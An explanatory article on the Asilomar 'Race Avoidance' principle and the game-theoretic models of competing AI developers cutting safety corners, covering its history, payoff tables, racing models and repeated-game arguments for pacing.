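# Race avoidance among AI developers: can rivals agree not to cut corners on safety?

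## What does the race avoidance principle ask for?

Race avoidance is cooperation among competing developers of artificial intelligence (AI) so that none of them gains by lowering its safety standards. A company that tests a new system for dangerous behaviour spends time and money doing so, and a rival that skips the tests may reach the market first. Each company may therefore cut corners, meaning it does less safety work than it would without pressure from rivals, even though all of them would prefer that nobody cut corners. The problem is most serious among frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples), because a failure in a very capable system could harm many people who never bought or used it.

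The term comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 statements on how people should develop AI. The fifth, titled "Race Avoidance", reads in full: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

### From a conference to a legislature

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, held its Beneficial AI conference from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists attendees including Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, Yann LeCun of Facebook, and Elon Musk. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and Musk founded xAI, so several future heads of rival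 frontier developers attended.

The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts that the organisers read existing reports on AI, compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage it, shortened the list, and surveyed the attendees before the conference. At the conference, small groups revised the draft, added new principles and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on every version, and each of the 23 principles on the final list had the support of at least 90% of them. Such a high threshold favours wording that hardly anyone objects to, which may be one reason why the fifth principle has so little detail.

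The list has since collected 5,720 signatures, from 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) names Hassabis, Musk, Stephen Hawking, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Jeff Dean of Google among the signatories. They signed as individuals, so a research director's signature does not bind the director's employer.

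The California Legislature's *ACR 215* (2018) is a resolution supporting the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, led the effort behind it. The resolution dates from 5 April. The Assembly passed it on 25 June and the Senate on 30 August, and it entered the statute record on 7 September. Kiley said the endorsement would help to reinforce "California's competitive edge" in AI, even though the principles include race avoidance. A resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and creates no duty for developers, and the institute acknowledged when it announced the vote that the principles set no enforceable policy. Five years later the Assembly voted 74 to 0 for a nearly identical text, the California Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023), but the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August and never adopted it.

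### Taking the sentence apart

"Teams" covers university laboratories, research groups inside companies, and the companies themselves, which do not all have the same power. A research group can keep its own tests thorough, but management usually decides the budget and the release date. The principle can therefore affect competition only if companies follow it.

To "actively cooperate", a developer has to do more than keep its own standards high and hope that others do the same. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a 2019 paper written at OpenAI by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, describes cooperation as developing AI responsibly "with the understanding that others will do likewise". To have a basis for that understanding, developers would at least have to tell one another what safety work they do and agree on how much is enough. They would probably also want a way to check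 whether rivals were keeping their word.

The term "safety standard" is less clear. It could mean a written technical specification, or just the level of care that is usual in the field. The sixth Asilomar principle comes closest to defining it: AI systems should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so where feasible. But the principle sets no test or threshold for meeting that aim. Askell and colleagues are more concrete. They say responsible development includes testing a system's safety and security while building it, assessing its social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon a project that falls short. In their view, the risk should be one that most people would consider tolerable given the severity of the possible harm, with acceptable evidence for the risk estimate. They concede that developers may find such risks extremely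 difficult to measure, and in 2019 they still saw little in the way of regulation, industry self-regulation or international standards written for AI.

The term "corner-cutting" is also hard to apply, because it implies a comparison with what the developer would have done without competitive pressure. Nobody outside the company can observe that, and managers may not know it themselves. By this definition, a company that never cared much about safety isn't cutting corners if it carries on as before. A written minimum standard would avoid this problem, because an inspector could compare the developer's conduct with the standard instead of guessing at its motives.

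The principle contains no such minimum, no provision for monitoring developers and no penalty for a breach. The organisers would not have thought this a fault, since they presented the principles as "aspirational goals" and as material for discussion in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The gaps still matter because, as Askell and colleagues point out, there may be no bright line between keeping an unclear agreement and breaking it, in which case a company cannot tell when its rival's conduct justifies a response.

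### A standard, a slowdown or a stop

People who argue about AI races often confuse three kinds of agreement. In the first, rivals set a minimum standard for the safety work each must do before a step such as releasing a model, but each can still move as fast as it can. In the second, they agree to limit the speed of development itself. One way to do this is pacing, which means letting capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. Some heads of AI companies called for pacing in 2026. In the third, rivals agree to stop a whole kind of development, either for a fixed time or until some condition is met.

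The fifth Asilomar principle is much weaker than the Future of Life Institute's later appeals. In March 2023 the institute called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Its *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for that appeal, more than five times as many as for the Asilomar principles. In 2025 the institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The fifth principle doesn't limit the speed of development or forbid any system, so a developer could accept it while rejecting both appeals.

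The categories can overlap. A standard that takes six months to meet will slow everybody down, and a standard that no one yet knows how to meet amounts to a stop. The practical difference is that a company that finds a quicker way to meet a standard may go ahead at once, while under an agreed slowdown it still has to wait. One early promise fits none of the three categories. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can learn and perform well across most kinds of intellectual work) before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would then leave the race while the other project continued.

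Companies can follow a shared safety standard and still compete. Suppose that company A needs ten months to build a system, company B needs eleven, and proper safety testing adds two months. If neither company tests, A releases in month 10 and B in month 11. If both test, A releases in month 12 and B in month 13, so A keeps its one-month lead. The order changes only if A tests alone, because B then releases in month 11 while A is still testing. Askell and colleagues make the same point more generally: when every company cuts back on safety, each ends up in about the same competitive position but with a riskier product. Companies that stop competing to do less safety work can still compete on research, price and quality.

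The example assumes that the tests cost A and B the same, but they may not. A company that can meet a standard more cheaply than its rival has a reason to argue for that standard whether or not it is the best one, so A and B could end up competing over what the agreement requires.

### Early attempts to act on it

In 2017 the institute interviewed researchers and ethicists about the principles. Most liked the fifth but doubted that anyone could carry it out. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017), the computer scientist Susan Craw expected cooperation between companies racing for a product to be "quite difficult to police", and the philosopher Susan Schneider worried about countries and corporations with a stake in secrecy. Patrick Lin, a philosopher of technology, wanted to build a cooperative culture first. But he noted in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017)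 that AI has none of the common training, licensing or professional identity that lets the legal and architectural professions hold their members to a code. He thought norms were much better than nothing but a poor primary line of defence.

*Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration* (Conn, 2017) reports more hopeful answers about the neighbouring principle on research culture. Shahar Avin, who studied catastrophic risk at Cambridge, argued that companies wanted skilled AI researchers so badly that the researchers could make demands about openness and choice of project, and so hold their employers to good practice. The psychologist Joshua Greene thought the principles were valuable because they could establish expectations "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". John Havens, who ran an AI ethics programme at the engineers' association IEEE, agreed with the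 sentiment and asked for a next step.

The AI Roadmap Institute, founded by GoodAI, a Prague company working on general AI, held a small workshop in Prague on 29 May 2017 on how to avoid a race among AI developers. Afanasjeva, Feyereisl and colleagues (2017) report in *Avoiding the Precipice* that participants mainly suggested starting where little commercial advantage is at stake, for example with joint training of staff or joint work between safety researchers and industry, and building trust from there. They also proposed a kind of anonymous helpline, through which any developer could draw on safety research without disclosing what it was building, and alliances that new members could join gradually. They also warned that some forms of cooperation that look sensible might make AI less safe.

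At a second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, the participants were no longer sure that the race should be avoided. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership record the view that competition is a useful stimulus and that one should perhaps "manage or guide" the race instead. They also record a worry that too much compromise would make an agreement too weak to matter. GoodAI planned to put the problem to the public as a prize competition opening in January 2018. It hoped entrants would work out, among other things, how to get the winner of a race to honour earlier agreements and what to do about developers who refuse to cooperate at all. The workshops produced sensible proposals and a long list of questions, but no agreement between companies.

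### Two games

Greene also told Conn that cutting corners is "really just an act of selfishness", the pursuit of a private good at everyone else's risk. Musk, whom Conn quotes in the same article, described something closer to fear: "If your competitor is racing toward AI and you don't, they will crush you." Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can represent both motives, and a promise not to cut corners affects them differently.

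Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to keep a safety standard or cut corners, without first seeing the other's choice. In each cell of the table below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. Higher is better, and the payoffs include everything the company cares about, such as its profit, its reputation and the harm it would suffer in an accident.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B keeps the standard | B cuts corners |
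|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by keeping the standard and 1 by cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners in either case, and the same is true for B. So both cut corners and get 1 each, although each would have had 3 if both had kept the standard. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma. Both players cutting corners is its only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone.

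Now suppose a company that cuts corners while its rival does not gets a payoff of 2 instead of 4, perhaps because customers leave or because it fears an accident of its own.

| Assurance game | B keeps the standard | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A cuts corners | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the standard, A now does best to keep it too, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If B cuts corners, A still does better to cut them too. This is an assurance game (also known as a stag hunt), in which each player prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to defect otherwise. The game has two Nash equilibria, one where both keep the standard and one where both cut corners. Companies can get stuck in the worse one because neither trusts the other, even if neither is selfish in Greene's sense.

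A promise from B can change A's choice in the assurance game but not, by itself, in the prisoner's dilemma. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will keep the standard. In the prisoner's dilemma, A expects 3p from keeping the standard and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from cutting corners. Cutting corners is worth one point more at every value of p, so even if A fully believes B's promise, A will cut corners unless something changes the payoffs. In the assurance game, A expects 3p from keeping the standard and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from cutting corners, so keeping the standard is better whenever p is above one half. A promise that raises p from 0.4 to 0.6 is therefore enough to make A keep the standard.

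Askell and colleagues give the general condition. Write a for a company's payoff when both cooperate, b when it cooperates alone, c when it defects alone and d when both defect. Cooperation is then rational if

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

How much trust this takes depends on the stakes. If a company that keeps the standard alone loses its business, so that b is −3 instead of 0 in the assurance game, p must exceed four fifths. There is also reason to discount the promise, because even a company that plans to cut corners wants its rival to keep the standard, since it then gets 2 instead of 1. Honest and dishonest companies therefore have the same motive to promise.

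The tables leave out that safety work comes in degrees, and that a company may fall below a standard without intending to or without its rival being able to tell. Askell and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications, and they leave open whether, and how badly, competition in AI will set each company's own interests against the interest the companies share. In the two tables, that depends only on the payoff to a company that cuts corners while its rival does not.

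## Why might a developer gain by cutting safety work?

The payoffs in the two tables above were invented. To tell which game AI companies are really in, we need to know what a company gains by cutting corners and what it risks. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) tried to work this out with a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

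### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions matter, because no other team finishes.

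A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the amount a team loses when another team wins safely. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, while a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when e = 1.

The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions adds one point to its score. That point is small compared with the usual differences in capability between teams if µ is 10, but it outweighs any such difference if µ is 0.5.

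Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now suppose one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, because the winner's AI works with probability s in either case and a rival's success costs the team e. The gain is therefore ε × se/µ.
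- Its AI also becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The loss is ε/n.

Cutting safety pays as long as se/µ is greater than 1/n. The teams stop cutting when the two are equal, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or s = 1 if µ is at least en. Below that point the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

If two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1 both start at a safety level of s = 0.8, a team that cuts its safety by 0.01 gains 0.008 from a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 from a higher risk of disaster, so it cuts. At s = 0.5, the gain falls to 0.005, which equals the loss, so neither team benefits from cutting further. The risk of disaster is then 50%. With five teams, each has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so extra risk lowers its expected payoff less. Safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

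Each team ends up with an expected payoff of 0.25, although each would have had 0.5 if both had kept s at 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises even though a disaster is the worst outcome for both teams.

Enmity between teams strongly affects the risk. If enmity, e, falls from 1 to 0.5, two teams with µ = 1 choose total safety and the risk drops from 50% to zero. With five teams, it drops from 80% to 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors therefore suggest that teams build trust, share discoveries, agree on common aims or merge. Sharing the winner's gains would have a similar effect. They are less hopeful about changing µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour lines of research where recklessness brings little advantage.

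### Why knowledge can raise the risk

The model gives different results when teams know more. If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', it chooses

s = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. A weak team takes more risk because it would probably lose anyway, so it gives up little by making a victory more dangerous.

If every team's capability is public, the most capable team wins, and its safety level depends on its lead Δ over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to set its safety just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning would be worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gains nothing by overtaking if s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, capped at 1 as before. A leader with a small lead therefore has to cut a lot of safety work to stay ahead.

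The formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

The third row shows most clearly why knowledge raises the risk. With no information, both teams choose total safety, since neither knows whether it is in a position where cutting safety would help it. Once a team knows its own capability, it chooses s = x/2. A team with a capability of 0.5 wins only one race in four, so it keeps a quarter of full safety. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 33%. When everything is public, the leader's safety equals its lead, so it cuts safety in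 the three quarters of races where its lead is less than 1.

In this model, having no information about capabilities is never worse than having private or public knowledge of them, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. In the fourth row, where enmity is lower, publishing all capabilities reduces the risk from 56% to 42%. So the model doesn't support a general rule that developers should keep their capabilities secret.

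It is also hard to see how companies could return to ignorance. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI developers were close to the no-information case, since they knew their own resources but not how difficult AI would be. Frontier developers can now test their rivals' released models but not their internal ones, so they are probably somewhere between the private-information and public-information cases.

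The result also applies only to knowledge of capabilities, so it gives companies no reason to hide their safety work from one another. The argument about capabilities changes when companies can respond to what they learn over time, as they can in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026).

### How later models change the result

The teams in this model move once, so they can't watch a rival and react. Only one team wins, and each unit of safety a team adds lowers its score by exactly one unit. Customers don't reward a team for being careful, and one team's safety research doesn't make another team's AI safer. Later one-shot models relax some of these assumptions, and some of the results change.

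In the original model, the highest score always wins, however small the lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states competing to introduce a dangerous military technology, and lets races vary in decisiveness, which is how much a small lead in performance raises the probability of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, which makes sense because a slight cut in safety raises the chance of winning by more.

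Emery-Xu and colleagues find that learning about rivals' capabilities can affect states in opposite ways. States that discover they are far apart compete less, but those that discover they are close have more reason to cut safety. Whether disclosure helps therefore depends partly on how close the rivals are likely to be, which nobody knows beforehand.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models each company as dividing scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when more companies divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

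Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita also find that companies expect to gain from achieving AGI only below a critical market size, but still race above it. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, where both work, that a company that stays out suffers from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. On this account, a chief executive can warn sincerely about AI and still build it as fast as possible. The same executive may also support regulation, because a rule for everyone would relieve the pressure on each company.

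Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. With few companies, more money or computing power may go toward additional safety work as well as speed. In that case, limits on computing power, which many people propose as a safety measure, could do harm.

The effect of the number of competitors is less settled than these results suggest. In the Oxford model, adding teams increases the risk when teams know either nobody's capabilities or everybody's, but can reduce it slightly when each team knows only its own, as the last two rows of the table show. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) finds that going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but adding more makes the players less reckless. All the players in that model choose the same level of activity, and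 only the most reckless one determines whether a given level is an equilibrium. A policy of merging AI companies would therefore need better support than any one of these models provides.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that the advantage of moving first can make companies deploy AI too early, especially if their technologies are alike. But companies may also wait too long in order to learn from rivals' experiments without paying for them. A developer that is in no hurry to be first has less reason to cut corners on safety.

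### Reasons to be careful anyway

Most industries reward speed, but not all of them race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that established industries such as pharmaceuticals avoid this because their companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. Customers may avoid an unsafe product or pay less for it, the company's reputation suffers, victims can sue, and regulators can fine the company or ban the product.

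AI companies also have market and legal incentives to make their products safe, but these are probably weaker than in other industries. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, much as airline passengers can't judge the software in the aircraft. The developer may not know how risky its system is either. Many of the harms fall on people who never bought the product, and a large enough disaster would cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit is a much weaker deterrent. If one company made a sudden leap in capability, it might gain a huge advantage before the market or the courts could react.

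In a pessimistic scenario described by Askell and her co-authors, competition also makes responsible development a collective action problem, in which every company would be better off if all of them cooperated but each expects to gain by defecting. This scenario requires at least a moderate first-mover advantage, and they note that arriving later is often better because a later company can learn from the leader's research and from how the market responds. They also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this and warn that treating companies that way can help make it true.

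Five factors make cooperation more likely, corresponding to the estimate p and the payoffs a, b, c and d in the condition at the end of the previous section. In that section's assurance game, where a = 3, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1, a company keeps the standard if p is above one half. The table shows how changing each payoff alone affects that threshold.

| Factor | What it concerns | Example | Company keeps the standard if p is above |
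|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | p, the estimate itself | p rises from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1/2, as before |
| Shared upside | a, both keep the standard | a rises from 3 to 4 | 1/3 |
| Low exposure | b, it keeps the standard and its rival cuts corners | b rises from 0 to 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Low advantage | c, it cuts corners and its rival keeps the standard | c falls from 2 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Shared downside | d, both cut corners | d falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/3 |

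Customers who pay more for safe products raise a and b. Regulators and courts that penalise unsafe ones lower c and d. The factors also affect one another. For example, if a company can see that its rival now has less to gain from cheating, it has good reason to trust the rival more.

In a prisoner's dilemma, c is larger than a, so both companies can keep the standard in equilibrium only if a rises or c falls until a is at least as large as c. Without that change, more trust, a higher b or a lower d is not enough. In the earlier table, where c was 4 and a was 3, a fine of more than one point for cutting corners would bring c below a.

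Askell and her co-authors also expect cooperation to be harder when the leading companies are close together, because a small cut in safety work can then change who wins. Disagreement about the danger makes cooperation harder too. A company that thinks the risk is small sees little reason to hold back, and a cautious rival that knows this has less reason to trust it.

### When a reckless winner also loses

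The AI researcher Katja Grace objects to calling AI development an arms race. The side that gets ahead in an ordinary arms race wins, but in AI, she wrote in Time in 2023, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", so even a selfish developer could lose by rushing.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, makes the argument with three games. In the arms race, building costs 1, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. Building is then the best choice whatever the other player does. In the "suicide race", both players lose everything, a loss of 10 each, if anyone builds. Neither player then has any reason to build, even if the other does. In the third game, there is a 50% chance that building destroys everything, and otherwise the arms race goes on as before. Its expected payoffs are:

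| Grace's third game | B holds off | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds off | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B holds off, A should hold off too, since 0 is better than −1. If B builds, A should build, since −6 is better than −10. This is an assurance game. But reaching the good outcome takes a lot of trust, because A should hold off only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to do the same.

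With the rest of Grace's numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below 45% and an assurance game if it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, holding off is best whatever the other player does. Grace chose the numbers only for illustration, and the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the cost of building an AI system.

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a more general threshold. Let W be the gain from winning safely and D the loss from disaster, both compared with a world in which nobody builds. The game becomes an assurance game when the chance of disaster is above W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk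 have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, then by their own estimates they aren't in a prisoner's dilemma.

Ordinary investment theory says that a company should wait longer before an irreversible step if a mistake would cost more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this does not hold for rivals racing to build AGI. A catastrophe would hit both of them whichever one caused it, so in the paper's model that harm cancels out when each decides whether to go first, and the main influence on the decision is fear that the other will get there first.

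We can test both arguments with a simple model of safety standards. Suppose two equally capable companies each choose either to keep a standard that removes the risk of disaster or to cut corners and run a risk q. If only one cuts corners, it is sure to win. Otherwise, each wins half the time. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −D to each company.

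If B cuts corners, A gets −qD by keeping the standard, because B wins and may cause a disaster. By cutting corners too, A gets (1 − q)/2 − qD. The expected loss from disaster, qD, is the same either way, so A does better by cutting corners however bad a disaster would be. If B keeps the standard, A gets 1/2 by keeping it too and 1 − q − qD by cutting corners. A disaster is now possible only if A cuts corners, so the size of the loss affects A's choice. A does better by keeping the standard whenever q is greater than 1/(2 + 2D), which is 5% if D is 9.

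The disagreement is mostly about what each company believes its rival will do. If a company is sure its rival will cut corners, its own caution can't protect it from the disaster. If it thinks its rival might keep the standard, it has a strong reason to keep it too, provided that cutting corners adds a few percentage points of risk. If cutting corners adds only a tenth of a point, D would have to be about 500 to have the same effect. Grace's games concern building AI at all, which may be much riskier than skipping one test, so her objection applies less to small cuts in safety work than to a reckless race.

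The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins. Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice, where one person decides to sprint because "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". If each company believes it is more careful than the others, each has an extra reason to get ahead, and at most one of them can be right. But a company's safety research may also help its rivals. In another of Grace's models, the opponent puts everything into speed, and a player who chooses full safety gives up a 50% chance of winning. Full safety is still the player's best choice, because half of its safety work carries over to the opponent, who is going to win.

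How much a company wants to win is just as uncertain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung, 2025) argues that the winner may not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, which would make racing less attractive. But a commenter on the LessWrong essay pointed out that building superintelligence quickly could let an individual leader live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Grace herself notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a great deal to the researchers and investors involved. In the Oxford model's terms, enmity between AI companies may be high even if the public has no stake in who wins.

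The speed at which companies are building AI doesn't show which game they are in, because they could all be racing even if racing is unwise for every one of them. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines cities hurrying to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers.

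## Can rivals restrain one another without an outside enforcer?

In the models of the previous section, each company chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to its rivals. Real developers release new AI models every few months, study what their rivals release and change their plans. A company that will face the same rival again can make its restraint depend on the rival's. That may keep both to an agreement that no court would enforce.

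Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section round after round, and each values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both keep the standard until somebody breaks it, then cut corners forever. Keeping the standard brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking it brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the standard is at least as good when δ is one third or more. So companies that care even moderately about the future can cooperate under the same payoffs that ruled out cooperation in a single round.

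Repetition helps less when breaches stay hidden. If B takes k rounds to notice that A has cut corners (the monitoring lag), A collects 4 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 1/3. With δ = 0.8, the agreement holds with a lag of four rounds but not five.

AI development differs somewhat from this kind of repeated game because a company's lead carries over from one round to the next, and a disaster could end the game for everybody. Fudenberg and Koh included both features in their September 2026 model to find out when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

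### A race against a moving safety threshold

At every moment, each of the two companies chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so it never falls. Safety research and institutions also advance, at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1, and their progress sets the threshold of capability up to which AI is harmless. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster may strike at any time. The hazard, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far above the threshold that company is, and it never falls as the distance grows. A company that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety work catches up.

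A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each extra unit of a company's own capability multiplies its profit by e^α, and each extra unit of its rival's capability divides that profit by e^β. Since α is larger than β, both companies earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate r. They ignore the harm a disaster would do to anyone else, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the companies took that harm into account.

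Pacing, for two companies that are level at the threshold, means that both develop at speed g and run no risk. Racing means that both develop at speed 1 and move away from the threshold at speed 1 − g. We can compare the two by dividing a company's expected discounted profits by its current profit. Under joint pacing, profits grow at the rate g(α − β), so the value is

P = 1/(r − g(α − β)).

Under joint racing, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard counts against them. If the hazard were a constant h, racing would be worth 1/(r − α + β + h). In general it rises during the race, so Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly what it is really worth. If R is the real value of racing forever from a tie at the threshold, then

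effective hazard = 1/R − (r − α + β).

It amounts to an average of the hazard over the whole race, in which the moments that contribute most to expected profit count most.

In the main example, α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, and the hazard rises by about 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. Racing companies reach a hazard of 0.9 after only 0.28 units of time, and the danger keeps growing. The effective hazard, which is an average, is still only 0.9 because the companies discount later profits heavily and may not survive to earn them.

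### Three regimes

Fudenberg and Koh test two plans. In the racing plan, both companies race whatever happens. In the pacing plan, a company that is behind races until it catches up, the company ahead stops or slows at the point that suits it best, and companies that are level at the threshold pace together. A plan is an equilibrium only if, from any starting combination of capabilities and safety, neither company could do better by departing from it.

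| Effective hazard | In the example | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1.0 | No | Yes |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing P with R. When two companies both race instead of pacing, the growth of their profits rises from g(α − β) to α − β, a gain of (1 − g)(α − β). If the effective hazard is smaller than this gain, racing is worth more to both of them, even counting the risk of disaster. A company at the threshold that races is then sure of at least R, because the worst its rival can do is race too, so no threat can keep it pacing.

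In this low-hazard regime, both companies prefer joint racing to joint pacing. They therefore aren't in a prisoner's dilemma, and they would turn down a pacing agreement even if a court could enforce it. The losses that might justify pacing fall on other people, and any restraint would have to come from outside the industry.

The upper cutoff concerns a company whose rival will race no matter what. The rival's progress does the same damage whatever the company does, so β drops out of the comparison, and racing raises the growth of the company's own profits from gα to α. Slowing down reduces the danger only while the company leads, since otherwise its rival's model would still be above the threshold. When the effective hazard is below (1 − g)α, this temporary reduction in danger is worth less to a leader than the growth it gives up. Above that level it is worth more, so a leader would slow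 down for a while even if its rival never will.

The cutoffs are (1 − g)β apart. The middle regime therefore exists only because each company's progress hurts the other, and it widens as that harm grows.

### Why both can prefer pacing and still race

The example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which puts it in the middle regime. From a tie at the threshold, joint pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.400, to each company, compared with 1/(2 + 0.9), or 0.345, for joint racing. Each would therefore gain about 16% if both paced.

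Now suppose A has a small lead, with a capability of 0.2, which is the threshold, while B is at 0.1. If A paces while B races, B catches up after 0.2 units of time. The value to A of slowing down depends on what B does next.

| A's choice | B's conduct after catching up | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Race at once | B never catches up | 0.345 |
| Pace until B is level | B paces too | 0.370 |
| Pace until B is level | B keeps racing | 0.340 |

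A gives up its lead in both of the last two rows. If B then paces, A gets lasting safety in return. If B keeps racing, A gains 0.2 units of time without risk and must go back to racing with no lead. As in the assurance game, each developer therefore does best to race if the other always races, and to pace if the other will pace in return. With these numbers A needs little trust, since pacing is the better choice if A thinks B is more than about 17% likely to pace in return.

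Some heads of AI companies have described preferences like these. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a companion paper, quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

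A company might hope to get its rivals to slow down by slowing down first. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that in the one-shot model of Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime, that works only if the rival already plans to slow down in response.

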